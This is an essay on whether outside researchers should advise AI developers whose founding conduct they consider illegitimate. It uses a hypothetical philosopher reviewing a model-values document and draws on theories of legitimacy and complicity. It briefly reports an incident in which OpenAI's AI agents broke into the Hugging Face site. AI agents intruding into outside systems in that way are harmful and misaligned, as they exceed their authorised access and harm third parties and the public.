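# Should researchers advise AI developers whose founding conduct they regard as illegitimate?

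## What is being asked, and of whom?

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems often ask outsiders for advice. They ask academics to comment on draft policies, philosophers and clergy to discuss how a model should behave, and specialist groups to test models for dangerous abilities. Some of these people believe the company asking them should not exist, or at least that its founders had no right to set it up the way they did. They have to decide whether to help anyway. People who work on AI safety and AI ethics disagree about this, and earlier generations had much the same argument about doctors who assisted interrogators, scientists who worked on nuclear weapons and firms that did business in apartheid South Africa.

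In this invented case, Nora Feld is a university philosopher who studies how machines should weigh competing duties. In November 2026 she gets an email from an employee of Larkfield, a developer, meaning a company or other body that builds general-purpose AI systems. Larkfield's staff have written a seventy-page document about the values its model should have, such as how honest to be, whom to obey and when to refuse, and they train the model on it. The employee asks Feld to read the next draft within three weeks and point out where it goes wrong. Larkfield offers $4,000, which she may turn down, asks her to keep the draft confidential, and would like to thank her by name when it publishes the final version.

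Feld thinks Larkfield should never have come into being. Its founders promised to do safety research and leave the building of powerful models to others, then broke that promise. They trained their first model on books whose authors never agreed to it. They are now developing a technology that Feld believes could kill a great many people who had no say in the matter. But she spots a mistake in the two sample pages included in the email. They require the model to accept correction from "Larkfield" but don't define who counts as Larkfield if a few executives try to take control of the model without the board's knowledge. She could fix that in an afternoon. If she declines, the employee will write to the next name on the list, a colleague who admires the company and probably wouldn't notice the gap.

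Real developers do send requests like this. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long statement of values, *Claude’s Constitution*, which thanks seventeen outside commenters by name, including a bishop and a priest. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped with the text. Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes months of consultation with religious scholars and philosophers.

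Feld's starting point is not very unusual either. Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes its strategy as a bet that it is better to take part and try to steer than to abstain, and it accepts that many reasonable people disagree. That concession falls well short of Feld's view, because one can think a better world would develop AI differently and still think the company has every right to develop it in this one.

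### Legitimacy and what it gets confused with

Feld objects to Larkfield's founding conduct, meaning what a developer did to get started and reach its position, including its promises, its sources of data and money, and its decision to enter the field. How the developer behaves today is a separate matter, since a company with an ugly history may now run careful safety tests. Feld may be mistaken about Larkfield's past, but she still has to work out what follows from her belief.

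She would express her conclusion by calling Larkfield illegitimate, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which for them includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. They are writing about bodies like the World Trade Organization, and an AI developer doesn't rule anyone in quite the same way, so the idea has to be adapted. A developer has legitimacy if it has the right to do what it does, including taking risks with other people's lives. It has perceived legitimacy if others believe it has that right, whether or not it does.

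Buchanan and Keohane point out that when people argue over whether the WTO is legitimate, they are typically arguing about the right itself, not about what anyone believes. The same is true of Feld and her admiring colleague, so a poll in which 80% of the public trusted Larkfield would not settle their disagreement. Feld's name in the acknowledgements might change the poll result, though, and raising a developer's perceived legitimacy in this way, intentionally or not, is legitimation. Legitimation would not supply the consent of the people Larkfield never asked.

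Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two meanings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for institutions modelled partly on those that govern nuclear technology, defines a legitimate process as one that "can be and is widely accepted as fair, appropriate or right" and that spreads the benefits of AI broadly. On that definition, a good publicity campaign would bring a project closer to legitimacy, which seems wrong. The paper also gives a clear version of Feld's worry: past a certain stage, a private company would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the gains. It raises a similar doubt about projects run by a single country, and a weaker one about a project run by several democracies. The worry is therefore about who gets a say, and replacing a company with a government would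 only partly remove it.

An institution can also be legal without being legitimate. The South African parliament under apartheid was legal under the constitution of the day, but it denied the vote to most of the people it governed, and hardly anyone now thinks it had the right to govern them. Likewise, Larkfield might have broken no law, but that would not answer Feld's objection.

Usefulness doesn't establish legitimacy either. Suppose an armed group seizes a town, keeps the water running and makes the streets safe. The residents may be glad of the water, but the group still has no right to be in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* discusses such cases as effective, or de facto, authority, which can exist without legitimacy. A developer whose model helps doctors read scans could likewise be useful without being legitimate.

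A legitimate body can also do harm. For example, a fairly elected council might hold hearings, vote and then build a bypass that gives local children asthma. The council decided badly, but it had the right to decide. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, held that legitimacy demands less than justice does, so that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his view, political institutions may be legitimate but unjust. His claim is about injustice rather than harm in general, but the reasoning plausibly applies to harm too, because a right to decide would be worth little if any bad decision ended it. Someone who thinks Larkfield's products are harmful therefore needs further reasons to conclude that Larkfield is illegitimate.

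### How close the help comes

Advising a developer means giving it expert judgement to guide its decisions, paid or unpaid, without being its employee. Engagement means any cooperation with a developer that is meant to change it, including advice, testing and employment.

*The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, an opinion article in a computing journal, presents the choice as working either within the system or outside it. "Within" covers taking a job at a technology company, taking its money and even using its products. This division is too coarse for Feld's purposes because it groups a salaried researcher with a critic who uses a platform to criticise it. The forms of help below are ordered roughly from the most distant to the closest. The entries describe what is usual, but individual arrangements vary a lot.

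| Form of help | Money from the developer | Secrecy | Part in the developer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice open to all | None | None | None beyond the text, which rivals and regulators can use too |
| A single private review | None, or a small fee | Covers one draft | Comments on one piece of work |
| A seat on an advisory board | Sometimes a stipend | Covers meetings and papers | Regular comments, often on questions the developer picks |
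| Third-party assessment | Varies | Covers much of what the assessor sees, though not all of its findings | Tests models or safety practices |
| A paid consultancy | Fees, often repeated | Covers most of the work | Carries out tasks the developer sets |
| Employment | Salary, often with shares | Broad, and may outlast the job | Builds or supports the product |

*Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, is an example of advice given at the greatest distance from the developer. It answers Anthropic's general invitation to critique Claude's constitution, and recommends that Anthropic anchor the document's undefined ethical terms in human rights law. It was published through the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on online safety, where anyone could read it and any other developer could act on it.

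A private request can lead to public advice too. Navon (2026) wrote *Claude’s Constitution*, a critique from the standpoint of Jewish ethics, in response to Anthropic's request for feedback, and published it. He is not an opponent, however, and tells his readers that the critique should not be taken to suggest that the constitution is unsound. Feld could also publish her feedback, but she would have to leave out that reassurance.

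The middle of the scale is messier than the table makes it look, because closeness mixes up how much an outsider sees with whom the outsider works for. A third-party assessor is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts, and will publish two reports. That is far more access than most consultants get, and the product is something for the public to read. Goodfire will publish as well, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So of two groups that OpenAI announced together as independent assessors,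 Apollo looks more like an auditor and Goodfire more like a consultant. (Critics dispute the word "independent" for all four, among them Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026); the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

### Why a review is not a small job

Much of the argument about helping AI developers is about whether to work for them. Critics argue that an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing. They also worry that her salary and shares bias her judgement, that the company restricts what she can say in public, and that outsiders take her presence as an endorsement. These objections also apply to Feld, some more strongly than others.

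The easiest difference to see is money. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares in the company were due to vest. An employee in that position has a strong financial reason to find the company's behaviour acceptable for another two months. Feld has $4,000 at stake, and she can turn it down and still do the review.

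She also depends very little on Larkfield. *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* suggests a useful exercise, which is to imagine openly challenging the organisation you are tied to and ask whether you would meet resistance, inaction or sanctions. Its example is Timnit Gebru, whom Google seemingly forced out after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. Feld would lose a future invitation. Her answer would change if Larkfield also paid for her research centre, and the article warns that technology companies often fund supposedly independent institutes and academic work.

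Feld would also have less to keep secret than a departing employee might. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance and alignment researcher who left OpenAI, refused to sign exit agreements that would have stopped him from voicing his concerns, according to NDTV. Such an agreement could silence someone about years of work. Feld's would cover only one draft, though that draft may be exactly what she most wants to criticise in public.

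The comparison with employment helps Feld least on her share of the work. She would put in a few days, against an employee's two thousand hours a year, but hours are a poor measure of contribution when the job is to edit a model's values. Anthropic describes its constitution as directly shaping how Claude behaves and as the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be. If Larkfield uses its document in the same way, one sentence of Feld's could affect more of the model's conduct than a year of somebody else's work on the billing system.

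The objection about endorsement may even be stronger for an outsider, since readers give more weight to the approval of someone with nothing to gain. Feld also won't be present when Larkfield's staff decide which comments to accept, and she may never find out why they rejected hers. Anyone who argues that a reviewer bears less responsibility than an employee because she is further away should usually expect her to have less influence for the same reason.

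### Four courses of action

Feld could advise Larkfield in order to reform it, trying to change how it makes decisions so that it has a better claim to do what it does. She might use the review to press for an outside body that could veto changes to the document. Or she could treat the review as harm reduction, which means lowering the damage an activity does without requiring that it stop. She would then fix the gap about who counts as Larkfield and expect nothing more from the company. She could also refuse, which means declining to take part on moral grounds, whether in a two-line reply to the employee or in an open letter with forty colleagues. Going further, she could actively oppose Larkfield, working to stop or constrain it against its will through campaigns, lawsuits or new laws.

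A reformer and a harm reducer could send Larkfield the same memo, but they would judge its success differently and so would give up at different points. If Larkfield fixes small errors year after year but ignores every suggestion about who controls it, the reformer has failed and should probably leave, while the harm reducer may have reason to stay.

Researchers can combine some of these courses. Feld can send her comments on the draft and also testify for a law that would close Larkfield down. Some real people already do combine them. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to manage superintelligent systems, and he later appeared among the outside commenters whom Anthropic thanks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is on the same list. In the summer of 2026 he also helped investigate OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing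 AI models. Mother Jones quotes his public complaint that the AI agents his team used for the analysis often got things wrong.

Neither man is quite in Feld's position. Kokotajlo left one developer and advised another, which could mean only that he trusts the second one more. Publishing the limits of an investigation is candid, but it falls short of opposition. *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* ends by recommending a combination of inside and outside work, and presents government regulation as the most promising route. A field can combine the two kinds of work fairly easily, since some people can advise while others campaign. It is harder for one person, because Larkfield may well stop sending drafts to someone who has just testified against it.

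Many researchers face some version of this choice in late 2026. Developers are inviting outsiders in. OpenAI has four assessors, though thezvi complains that their access falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Meanwhile, some of the developers' own staff are leaving in protest. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention set off by Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. But some who share these fears have stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that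 when Coxon left, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

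## Does a wrong at a developer's founding count against advising it now?

Most of what Feld holds against Larkfield began years ago. Someone at the company could fairly ask what it has to do with a draft she would read this month.

The answer depends partly on whether Larkfield is still committing the wrong. The main question about a finished wrong is what the wrongdoer owes the victims (repair), but if the wrong continues, there is also the question of whether a helper shares responsibility for it (complicity). Suppose a man stole a car in 2019 and an accountant helps him with his tax return today. She has no part in the theft, although she may think he should pay the car's owner before he pays her. If he still steals cars and she helps him plan his routes, she is helping with the thefts.

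Critics make four complaints about how the real developers were founded and reached their current position, and some of these wrongs are much closer to being over than others.

### Risk without consent

The most serious complaint is that developers endanger people without their consent. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing new models. They cite the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). One of those leaders, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

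Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Both cases have barely started, so their claims are still allegations.

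OpenAI replied to Bonta that he was singling out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the incident. That reply is about the care OpenAI took and doesn't answer Feld's complaint about consent. OpenAI's leaders come closer to answering it when they compare AI with cars. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they wrote that society didn't stop people driving but improved the roads and enforced seat-belt laws. Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders that they set the company up largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

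The car comparison has some force, because a rule that required everyone's consent to every risk would ban driving, flying and most chemistry. But pedestrians can vote for the legislatures that set speed limits and decide who may drive, and that vote substitutes for individual consent. The US Congress has so far stopped short of regulating AI. AI also might kill everyone, which a car crash can't do.

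If imposing this risk is wrong, a developer repeats the wrong whenever it trains or releases a more capable model. OpenAI said this autumn that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it intends to resume.

### A charity turned company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It later took outside investment through a for-profit arm, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside shareholders' returns. California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the plan for this change for a year and a half, then announced that he had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to make safety a priority (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The nonprofit,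 now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls the company. Its stake was worth $130 billion at the time of the conversion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk himself had accepted in 2018 that it would probably need a for-profit arm, and they accused him of trying to sabotage a competitor. Even if they are right about Musk, the charity existed for the public's benefit, so his motives don't determine whether the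 public lost something.

In late 2026 the argument is about whether the Foundation's control is real. *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Although openly hostile, *OpenAI Report Card* concedes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control.

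The restructuring is over, but the directors still control the developer. Directors who owe their first duty to a charitable mission have to honour it at every meeting, so the wrong continues if they put investors first. An outsider can read the list of directors but can't watch them decide, so she may not be able to tell whether the wrong has ended.

### Pirated books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission under American copyright law. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than seven million pirated books to a "central library" (The Indian Express, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*). Anthropic faced a trial with potential damages in the hundreds of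 billions of dollars and settled for $1.5 billion.

A second judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). In September the authors' lawyers told the court in a *Status Report* (2026) that the fund held about $2,203.56 per work after fees and expenses. The fund had yet to receive Anthropic's last $450 million, which should add roughly $1,000 per work. The administrators expected to send the first payments by 15 November, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*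 (2026) notes.

Many people got nothing from the settlement. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* reports that one objector complained it left out more than two million foreign works and works without US registration, and that the judge overruled the objections. Some 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). More than a hundred of them have since filed their own suit, announced in EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026). Music publishers are also seeking more than $3 billion over some 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. Anthropic has responded to the authors that training on books is fair use and that this remains the law.

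Whether this wrong is finished depends on what the wrong was. If it was the piracy, it is nearly finished, and the remaining dispute is mostly about who gets paid and how much. But someone could think that training on a writer's work without asking is wrong whatever copyright law permits. On that view, the wrong continues for as long as the company sells a model trained that way, and the $3,000 is a late payment for something the writer never agreed to sell. Feld should decide which view she holds before deciding whether a settlement would satisfy her.

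### Joining the race

OpenAI's charter of 2018 warned against a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that came close to general AI first. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, wrote in 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Both companies now compete at the front. (Other founding promises have gone too, such as Google DeepMind's pledge on military work.)

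Anthropic still argues for slowing down, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes its October share-sale filing to mean that it won't slow down alone. He reads the filing as a plan to have AI take over AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The sale could raise as much as $64.35 billion, which, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, puts Amodei's case for slowing down "in an uncomfortable light".

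Anthropic defends its decision to develop AI as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and it can offer some evidence of care. It limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, which may have reduced its revenue. A critic can accept all of this and still object that a developer who joins the race gives its rivals a reason to speed up.

The decision to enter and the broken promise are in the past, though a donor or an early recruit who relied on the promise might still deserve an apology or her money back. The racing continues with each new model, and a company that says it can't slow down unless its rivals do gives its critics little reason to expect it to stop soon.

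### Can circumstances turn a wrong into a right?

Larkfield could admit all of this, and even that perhaps it should never have started. But it could argue that several rivals now build models as powerful as its own, and that the least careful of them would take its customers if it closed.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known argument of this kind in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which is about land that settlers took from indigenous peoples. He imagines groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group unjustly starts using another group's waterhole without permission. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole. The owners would now have to share their water with anyone who needed it, including the intruders, so the intruders may go on drinking and their presence is no longer unjust. Waldron says the drought has superseded the injustice.

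The main objection is that this rewards wrongdoers who wait. If a thief's claim can improve with age, he has good reason to keep what he stole. Waldron anticipated this, and answers that his argument does not depend on the passage of time. The intruders may drink only because the owners would have had to share with them in a drought even if nobody had ever intruded. They gain nothing from the original wrong, so they had no reason to commit it.

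So Feld should ask whether a newcomer with a spotless record would have the right to do what Larkfield does now. If the newcomer could rightly build such a model because rivals are building them anyway, Larkfield's history may not bar it from doing the same. If the newcomer would also be imposing a grave risk on people without their consent, then the change in circumstances hasn't given anyone that right, including Larkfield.

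Waldron's answer also works less well if the intruders caused the drought. A developer that joined the race helped create the rivalry it now offers as its excuse. Letting it gain a right from an emergency it helped create seems perverse, because that would reward the behaviour the objection is about. Feld may still have a duty to help. If only one waterhole is left, somebody has to ration the water sensibly, whoever caused the drought. Changed circumstances can give an outsider a good reason to help Larkfield without giving Larkfield any right to its position.

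### Is the fee a share of the proceeds?

If Larkfield never pays the authors whose books it used, Feld would be taking money from a company that owes it to them. The political theorist Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who gain from a wrong can owe something to its victims, even if they did nothing wrong and never asked for the gain. He reasoned that someone who sincerely condemns an injustice must want its effects undone, and she can't consistently want that while keeping the effects that suit her. The duty matters most when the wrongdoer can't or won't pay.

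Carl Knight replied in 2013 that the examples used to support this view equally support the simpler view that people with undeserved good luck should help people with undeserved bad luck. Suppose one neighbour loses his savings to a thief and another loses the same amount in a flood. A bystander who gained from the theft may feel that she owes the first neighbour more, but it is hard to say why, since both are equally poor and neither deserved it. Other critics doubt that anyone can owe something for a benefit she had no chance to refuse.

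That last objection doesn't help Feld, who knows Larkfield's history and can turn the fee down, but her link to the wrong is weak. Larkfield's money comes from investors and customers, some of whom came because a model trained on pirated books worked well, but the company's cleaners and landlord are paid from the same money. The link still matters somewhat, because her $4,000 fee would be more than the rights holders of one book can expect from the Anthropic settlement.

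Butt's argument leads to the slightly odd result that Feld would do more for the authors by taking the $4,000 fee and giving it to them than by declining it. If she declines, the money stays with Larkfield, which she believes has the worst claim to it.

Access is harder to pass on. Reading the draft would teach Feld things that could help her own research, and Larkfield can offer her this only because of the position it gained by breaking its promise. No author is worse off because she reads it. If she owes anyone something in return, it is probably the people Larkfield puts at risk. The obvious way to benefit them would be to tell them what she learned, but the confidentiality agreement would forbid that.

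### The Nazi data

Doctors have argued for decades about whether to use the results of a far worse wrong. In 1942 and 1943, SS doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put prisoners in tanks of ice water and recorded how their bodies cooled. At least eighty people died. An American army investigator wrote up the results in 1945, and researchers studying cold-water survival kept citing them.

Those who wanted to use the Nazi data argued that it might save people from drowning or freezing, that no decent scientist could ever repeat the measurements, and that throwing them away would do nothing for the dead. In *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?* (1984), Kristine Moe argued that researchers should use the data only if they were sure that it was sound and that nothing else would do, and that they should acknowledge the horror that produced it.

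Opponents argued that citing the experimenters treats murderers as colleagues and uses their victims a second time, and they feared it would encourage others to do the same. Henry Beecher, an American doctor who exposed unethical experiments on patients in the 1960s, had already argued that journals should not publish results obtained unethically, even if medicine lost useful knowledge as a result. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped Nazi data on phosgene, a poison gas, from a study after some of its own scientists protested. In 1990 Robert Berger, a surgeon, reviewed the surviving evidence from the Dachau experiments and concluded that the work was too inconsistent, and its lead experimenter too dishonest, for anyone to rely on it.

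Nobody on either side thought that forty years had made the experiments acceptable. Supporters appealed to present need. Feld should likewise conclude from Waldron's argument only that need may justify using what a wrongdoer left behind, not that it makes the wrong any less bad. Moe's demand for an honest acknowledgement also fits Butt's view quite well. A sailor who survives because of the Dachau figures has benefited from murder, and an honest account of where the figures came from is one of the few things anyone can still give the victims.

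The comparison fails in one respect, because a scientist who used the Dachau figures took something from dead men and a defeated regime and gave them nothing useful in return, while Feld would be helping a company that is still running and will use her help to build its next model. The Nazi case is therefore a closer match for a researcher who studies a model Larkfield has already released than for an adviser. Piracy is also far less serious than murder, and most of the authors are alive and can say whether a payment satisfies them. Berger's example still applies, though. Before Feld agonises over whether to accept tainted access, she should find out whether it is worth having, for instance by asking earlier reviewers what Larkfield did with their comments.

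### What would put it right

Compensation could remedy most of the wrong of copying the books. Larkfield could pay every author whose book it copied, including the foreign and unregistered ones, delete the files, and ask permission next time. Feld might still be angry, but she would have trouble saying what else the company should do. If she objects to the training itself, Larkfield would also have to get the authors' consent to keep using the model, or withdraw it.

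OpenAI could answer much of the complaint about its charity by changing its conduct. It could give most of the Foundation's board seats to people with no role in the company, and publish when they overruled the company. But OpenAI couldn't close the matter itself. The charity exists for the public, so someone who answers to the public has to judge whether the arrangement is good enough. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made that judgment in 2025, and a year later he was suing the company over safety.

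A developer that stops racing still can't stop the competitors it spurred on. Anthropic's position that the industry has to slow down together may be sincere, but it also means that Anthropic can't carry out its proposed solution alone.

No private remedy could meet the complaint about risk. Compensation requires survivors to receive it and someone able to pay. Anthropic warns in its own filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond what insurers can cover, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Changing the company's conduct can reduce the danger and is well worth doing, but nobody agreed to the risk that remains. Customers can at least choose whether to use the product, even if Anthropic admits that its effects on mental health "are not yet fully understood", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers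 Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Bystanders have no such choice. A company can't ask eight billion people individually, so the only realistic substitute for their consent is control by a public body with the authority to set limits and to say no. Some states are already seeking such control through the courts. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

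In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Abiri (2026) makes a related argument about the kind of document Feld would review. He praises the seriousness of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but says that publishing a text does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. He also worries that the more thorough such a text becomes, the more it seems to settle questions that the public should decide. If he is right, Feld's corrections could improve Larkfield's document but make this problem slightly worse. That doesn't mean she should leave the mistake in, because a model that obeys the wrong executives is much more dangerous than a document that seems to settle too much.

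Abiri suggests that the public could help draft these texts, or that public bodies could interpret them and require developers to train their models to follow those interpretations. Anthropic tried something like the first idea in 2023, when about a thousand Americans contributed principles for a model. Their version and the company's own overlapped by roughly half, and the model trained on the public version showed less social bias than the one trained on the company's and performed about as well. But Anthropic chose to run the experiment and could ignore the result, and nobody outside the United States took part.

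## When does advice make the adviser complicit?

If Feld is right that Larkfield wrongs the public again with each more capable model it releases, her advice could make her complicit in the next release. Whether it does depends on what the advice contributes and perhaps on why she gives it. Philosophers disagree about how much each matters.

Feld's case alone doesn't show the disagreement well, so suppose Larkfield also writes to two people who share her low opinion of it. Owen Pratt runs a small third-party assessor. Larkfield wants him to test whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it has promised its board not to release the model until he clears it. Marta Lind is an engineer who studies why models go wrong in long tasks. She would show Larkfield how to make its model more reliable, which would prevent some accidents and also win it customers.

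### Joining in

Feld and Lind could both say that Larkfield will release its model with or without them. Christopher Kutz, an American philosopher of law, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a wrong that would have happened without them. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew changed the number of dead. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, no airman would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz therefore holds that a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally takes part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*).

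For Kutz, taking part requires a participatory intention, meaning that a person intends to do their own part in something a group is doing together. A bomb aimer over Dresden had this intention, unlike a man who spent the war at home in Iowa. Accountability need not mean punishment. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that the airman owes something closer to regret, honest memory and self-scrutiny.

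Pratt fits this account fairly well. If he sees his tests as a step in getting the model released, he is participating in the release and is accountable for it, even if Larkfield would have broken its promise and gone ahead without him. Feld may not fit, because she could correct the draft without wanting Larkfield to release anything. Kutz discusses people like her separately, as cases of facilitation, meaning aiding a wrong without intending to promote it. But "helping Larkfield release a safe model" and "making Larkfield's model less dangerous" can describe the same work. If Feld's accountability depends on which description she had in mind, she has a reason to choose the one that makes her look better.

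### Helping through someone else's choice

The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without contributing to it causally, and that an accomplice contributes through the wrongdoer's own action. If a man pays a hitman to shoot his rival, the client causes the death, but the hitman does the killing. The client is responsible for getting the hitman to kill, but calling him the killer would deny the hitman's responsibility for what he chose to do.

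It follows that advice with no effect can't make anyone complicit. If Larkfield's staff never open Feld's memo, her attempt to help them might still be wrong, but it isn't complicity, just as attempted murder isn't murder. Help can count without being necessary, though. Someone who lends a burglar a crowbar has helped with the burglary even if the burglar could have climbed through a window. He has to explain why he lent it, and he can't just say that the house was going to be burgled anyway. Gardner allows that excuse only to people who acted to prevent something worse, which is why it sounds feeble from an arms dealer. Feld could use it honestly if she accepted because her replacement would miss the gap.

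Gardner thought a person could sometimes be an accomplice by failing to prevent a wrong, so on his view refusing to advise may not avoid complicity. Such cases are fairly rare, because people can usually control their own conduct much better than anyone else's, and it makes sense for them to concentrate on that. But Feld has already seen the gap in Larkfield's document and could report it in one email. If she says nothing and an executive later uses the gap to take control of the model, her silence might count as a contribution too.

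### A matter of degree

After a medical information session in a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked the doctor Chiara Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer may have protected his victims from disease, but she had also given a rapist advice about rape. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* recounts this exchange from the opening of the book Lepora wrote with the philosopher Robert Goodin. The book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013), treats complicity as a matter of degree and as something that can sometimes be the right choice.

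Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. A person is complicit if she contributes to a wrong, knowing that she is contributing and that it is wrong. She doesn't have to join in, and they criticise Kutz for blurring the distinction between contributing and joining. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. A complicit person also doesn't have to want the wrong to succeed. Lepora and Goodin imagine a doctor who sells a woman sedatives, knowing that she will drug her husband with them to see her lover. The doctor would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but he is still complicit. A person who meets this threshold only has "a case to answer", and she may have a good answer.

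People who carry out part of the wrong itself are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives two examples from technology. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses of it. Consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are co-principals. An adviser who starts by commenting on a model and ends up configuring it may become a co-principal without noticing.

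The summary gives this formula for complicit blameworthiness (CB):

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the wrong itself is. The wrongdoer's excuses don't lower it. If Larkfield's founders sincerely believe they are saving the world, that may reduce their blame, but it doesn't reduce Feld's.
- RF, the responsibility factor, is about whether the helper acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the act was wrong. It falls to zero if any of these is missing, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame.
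- CF, the contribution factor, is how much the help did. It depends on whether the wrong could have happened without it, how close it came to the final act, whether the helper could have reversed it, and whether she helped plan the wrong or only went along with it.
- SP, shared purpose, is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants.

The result is what philosophers call pro tanto blame, which is blame for the complicity alone, before considering any reasons for the act. Lepora and Goodin think complicity remains wrong in itself but can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Oskar Schindler's factories, for example, supplied the German war effort, but by running them he saved more than a thousand Jewish workers, whom he couldn't have protected by resigning.

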